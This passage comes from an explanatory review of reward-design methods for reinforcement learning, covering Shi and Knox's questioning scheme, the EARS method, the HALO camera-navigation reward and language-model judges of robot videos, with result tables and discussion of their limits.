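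| 1 | more than 1 minute | less than 1 minute |
| 2 | more than 3 minutes | 20 seconds to 1 minute |
| 3 | more than 7 minutes | 36 seconds to 1 minute |
| 4 | 7 to 15 minutes | 47 seconds to 1 minute |
| 5 | 9.7 to 15 minutes | 53 seconds to 1 minute |

After the mistake, every correct answer pushes the estimate towards one minute, where it stays. The software never asks about anything above a minute again, because it treats that range as settled. No later answer can therefore contradict the first one, and the final weights look consistent. Shi and Knox count this consistency as an advantage, but that assumes people never make mistakes.

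They report no experiments and don't say how to catch a wrong answer. The obvious precaution is to repeat some early questions in a different form. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the answers would also help if some later questions revisit the same trade-off, because the model allows for error in every answer.

### Comparing runs that never happened

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested a similar idea with EARS, a method meant for tasks where trying out policies is slow or dangerous. It therefore builds the whole reward without running the simulator.

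Two copies of a language model first hold a structured conversation, one playing the person who wants the task done and the other an adviser. They agree on a few reward terms, write them as code and guess the range of each term's total. The software then invents runs by picking random totals within those ranges. It looks for pairs of runs whose ranking varies most across the remaining candidate weights, and it varies at most two terms at a time to keep the question simple. Finally, it fits weights to the answers.

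The tests used three of Pan and colleagues' simulations, which involve insulin doses, motorway traffic and lockdown rules. Each had two different "true" rewards for EARS to recover. A language model answered the comparisons after reading a description of what the imaginary client wanted. The alternative was to give a language model the same description and have it write the reward directly. The scores are Trajectory Alignment Coefficients, where 1 means the new reward ranks runs exactly as the true one does:

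| What the true reward favours | Written directly | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: low health risk | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: low cost and low risk of death | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Traffic: high average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: high speed with safe distances | 0.27 | about 0 |

EARS helped most on the first insulin reward, where writing the reward directly worked badly. It made little difference when the objective was speed alone, which a language model can specify without help.

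In the last row EARS did worse, and its reward was practically unrelated to the true one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't explain why. The true reward in that case drops to zero after a collision and penalises gaps between vehicles only when they are under one second, so it isn't a plain weighted sum. A few totals per run may not capture that, though the direct method, which could use any formula, didn't do well either.

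Each result is an average of three attempts, which in some cases varied widely. The researchers didn't train any policies with the finished rewards, so the scores measure how well EARS ranks existing runs, not how a robot or insulin pump would behave.

No people answered the comparisons. Many of the invented runs are physically impossible, because the software can pair a very strict lockdown with any number of infections. A language model will still produce an answer when asked to compare such runs, but whether a doctor could give a meaningful one is still unknown.

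### Yes-or-no questions for a robot with a camera

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) does use human answers in building a reward for robots that navigate by camera. Annotators reviewed about 140,000 video frames from robots that people had steered by remote control. For each scene, they answered whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or behaving badly. They could reuse their answers until the scene changed.

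The software turned the answers into a ranking of 25 possible actions, combining five speeds with five turning rates. Actions close to what the human driver did ranked higher, and a yes to a question shifted the ranking in that direction. A neural network then learned to predict the rankings from the camera image using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole lists. Plackett-Luce treats a ranking as a series of choices, with the top action chosen from all 25, the next from the remaining 24, and so on. This avoids 300 separate comparisons for each frame.

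However, the annotators never ranked anything. Five answers can't determine the order of 25 actions, so most of the order comes from a formula the researchers wrote. The formula also treats "the robot can turn left" as a reason to prefer turning left, even though an action can be possible without being preferable.

The researchers drove a real wheeled robot ten times with each method in each of three places. The table shows how often it reached the goal without a collision:

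| Place | Policy with hand-written reward | Policy with HALO | Dynamic window | Dynamic window with HALO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor crossing with pedestrians | 50% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Pavement in low light | 10% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Corridor with glass walls | 0% | 80% | 0% | 40% |

The two policies in the table used the same learning method, so the difference between them is good evidence for the learned reward. With another learning method, the HALO policy succeeded in 10%, 70% and 10% of runs, and the policy trained on the hand-written reward never succeeded. The corridor is partly a test of sensors, because the dynamic window method relied on a laser scanner, which doesn't detect glass, while HALO used the camera. Outside the corridor, the dynamic window method, which dates from the 1990s, did at least as well as any learned policy.

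HALO still uses some hand-set weights, because the learned reward has no information about where the robot is going. Seneviratne and colleagues therefore added it to two ordinary terms, weighting the learned reward by 1/5, distance from the goal by 1/5 and facing the wrong way by 1. These weights determine how much discomfort the robot will cause pedestrians in order to get a metre closer to its goal. They are harder to interpret than the weights in Long and colleagues' reward, because the output of a neural network has no units.

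The robot also had faults that nobody could trace to a particular number. It sometimes avoided an obstacle and then turned back into it once the obstacle was out of view, and it misjudged its own width.

### What the designer still has to decide

With these methods, a designer no longer has to write code or set weights by hand, and a search can try more rewards in a day than a person could in months. But the designer or a language model still has to choose the reward's terms. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the conversation about terms and built their imagined runs from the simulator's raw measurements, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 for one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 for the other. The answers in this test came from a stand-in for the true reward, so poor judgment can't explain the drop.

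A person or a model also has to judge the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared human and model ratings of how completely a robot had done its task against the benchmark's own scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. People were off by about 0.23 on average, however good the policy was. Claude Opus 5 did about as well as people on poor policies but was off by about 0.42 on the best ones, so it is least reliable in the last rounds of a search, when the choice is between good policies. It also rated videos that didn't show whether the robot had succeeded, until a person noticed and changed the camera view.

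A flawed judge can still be useful. The same researchers built a search guided only by the model's ratings of videos, and it beat every published method they had tested except REvolve. But a video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm, so the judge needs that measurement too, and a person has to realise that it matters.

The wording of the request matters too, because people now state their preferences in it. For one of the lockdown rewards, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried a description that gave the exact exchange rates, such as that an extra 1% of the population in critical condition is as bad as the strictest lockdown. Even with these numbers, the reward the language model wrote directly was almost unrelated to the true one, and EARS reached only 0.32.

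The more realistic description of the same objective contained no numbers, only the goal of keeping both critical cases and restrictions as few as possible, with a careful balance between them. A language model that answers comparisons on that basis has to supply its own trade-off between illness and lockdown. The client can calculate that trade-off by dividing one weight in the finished reward by another.
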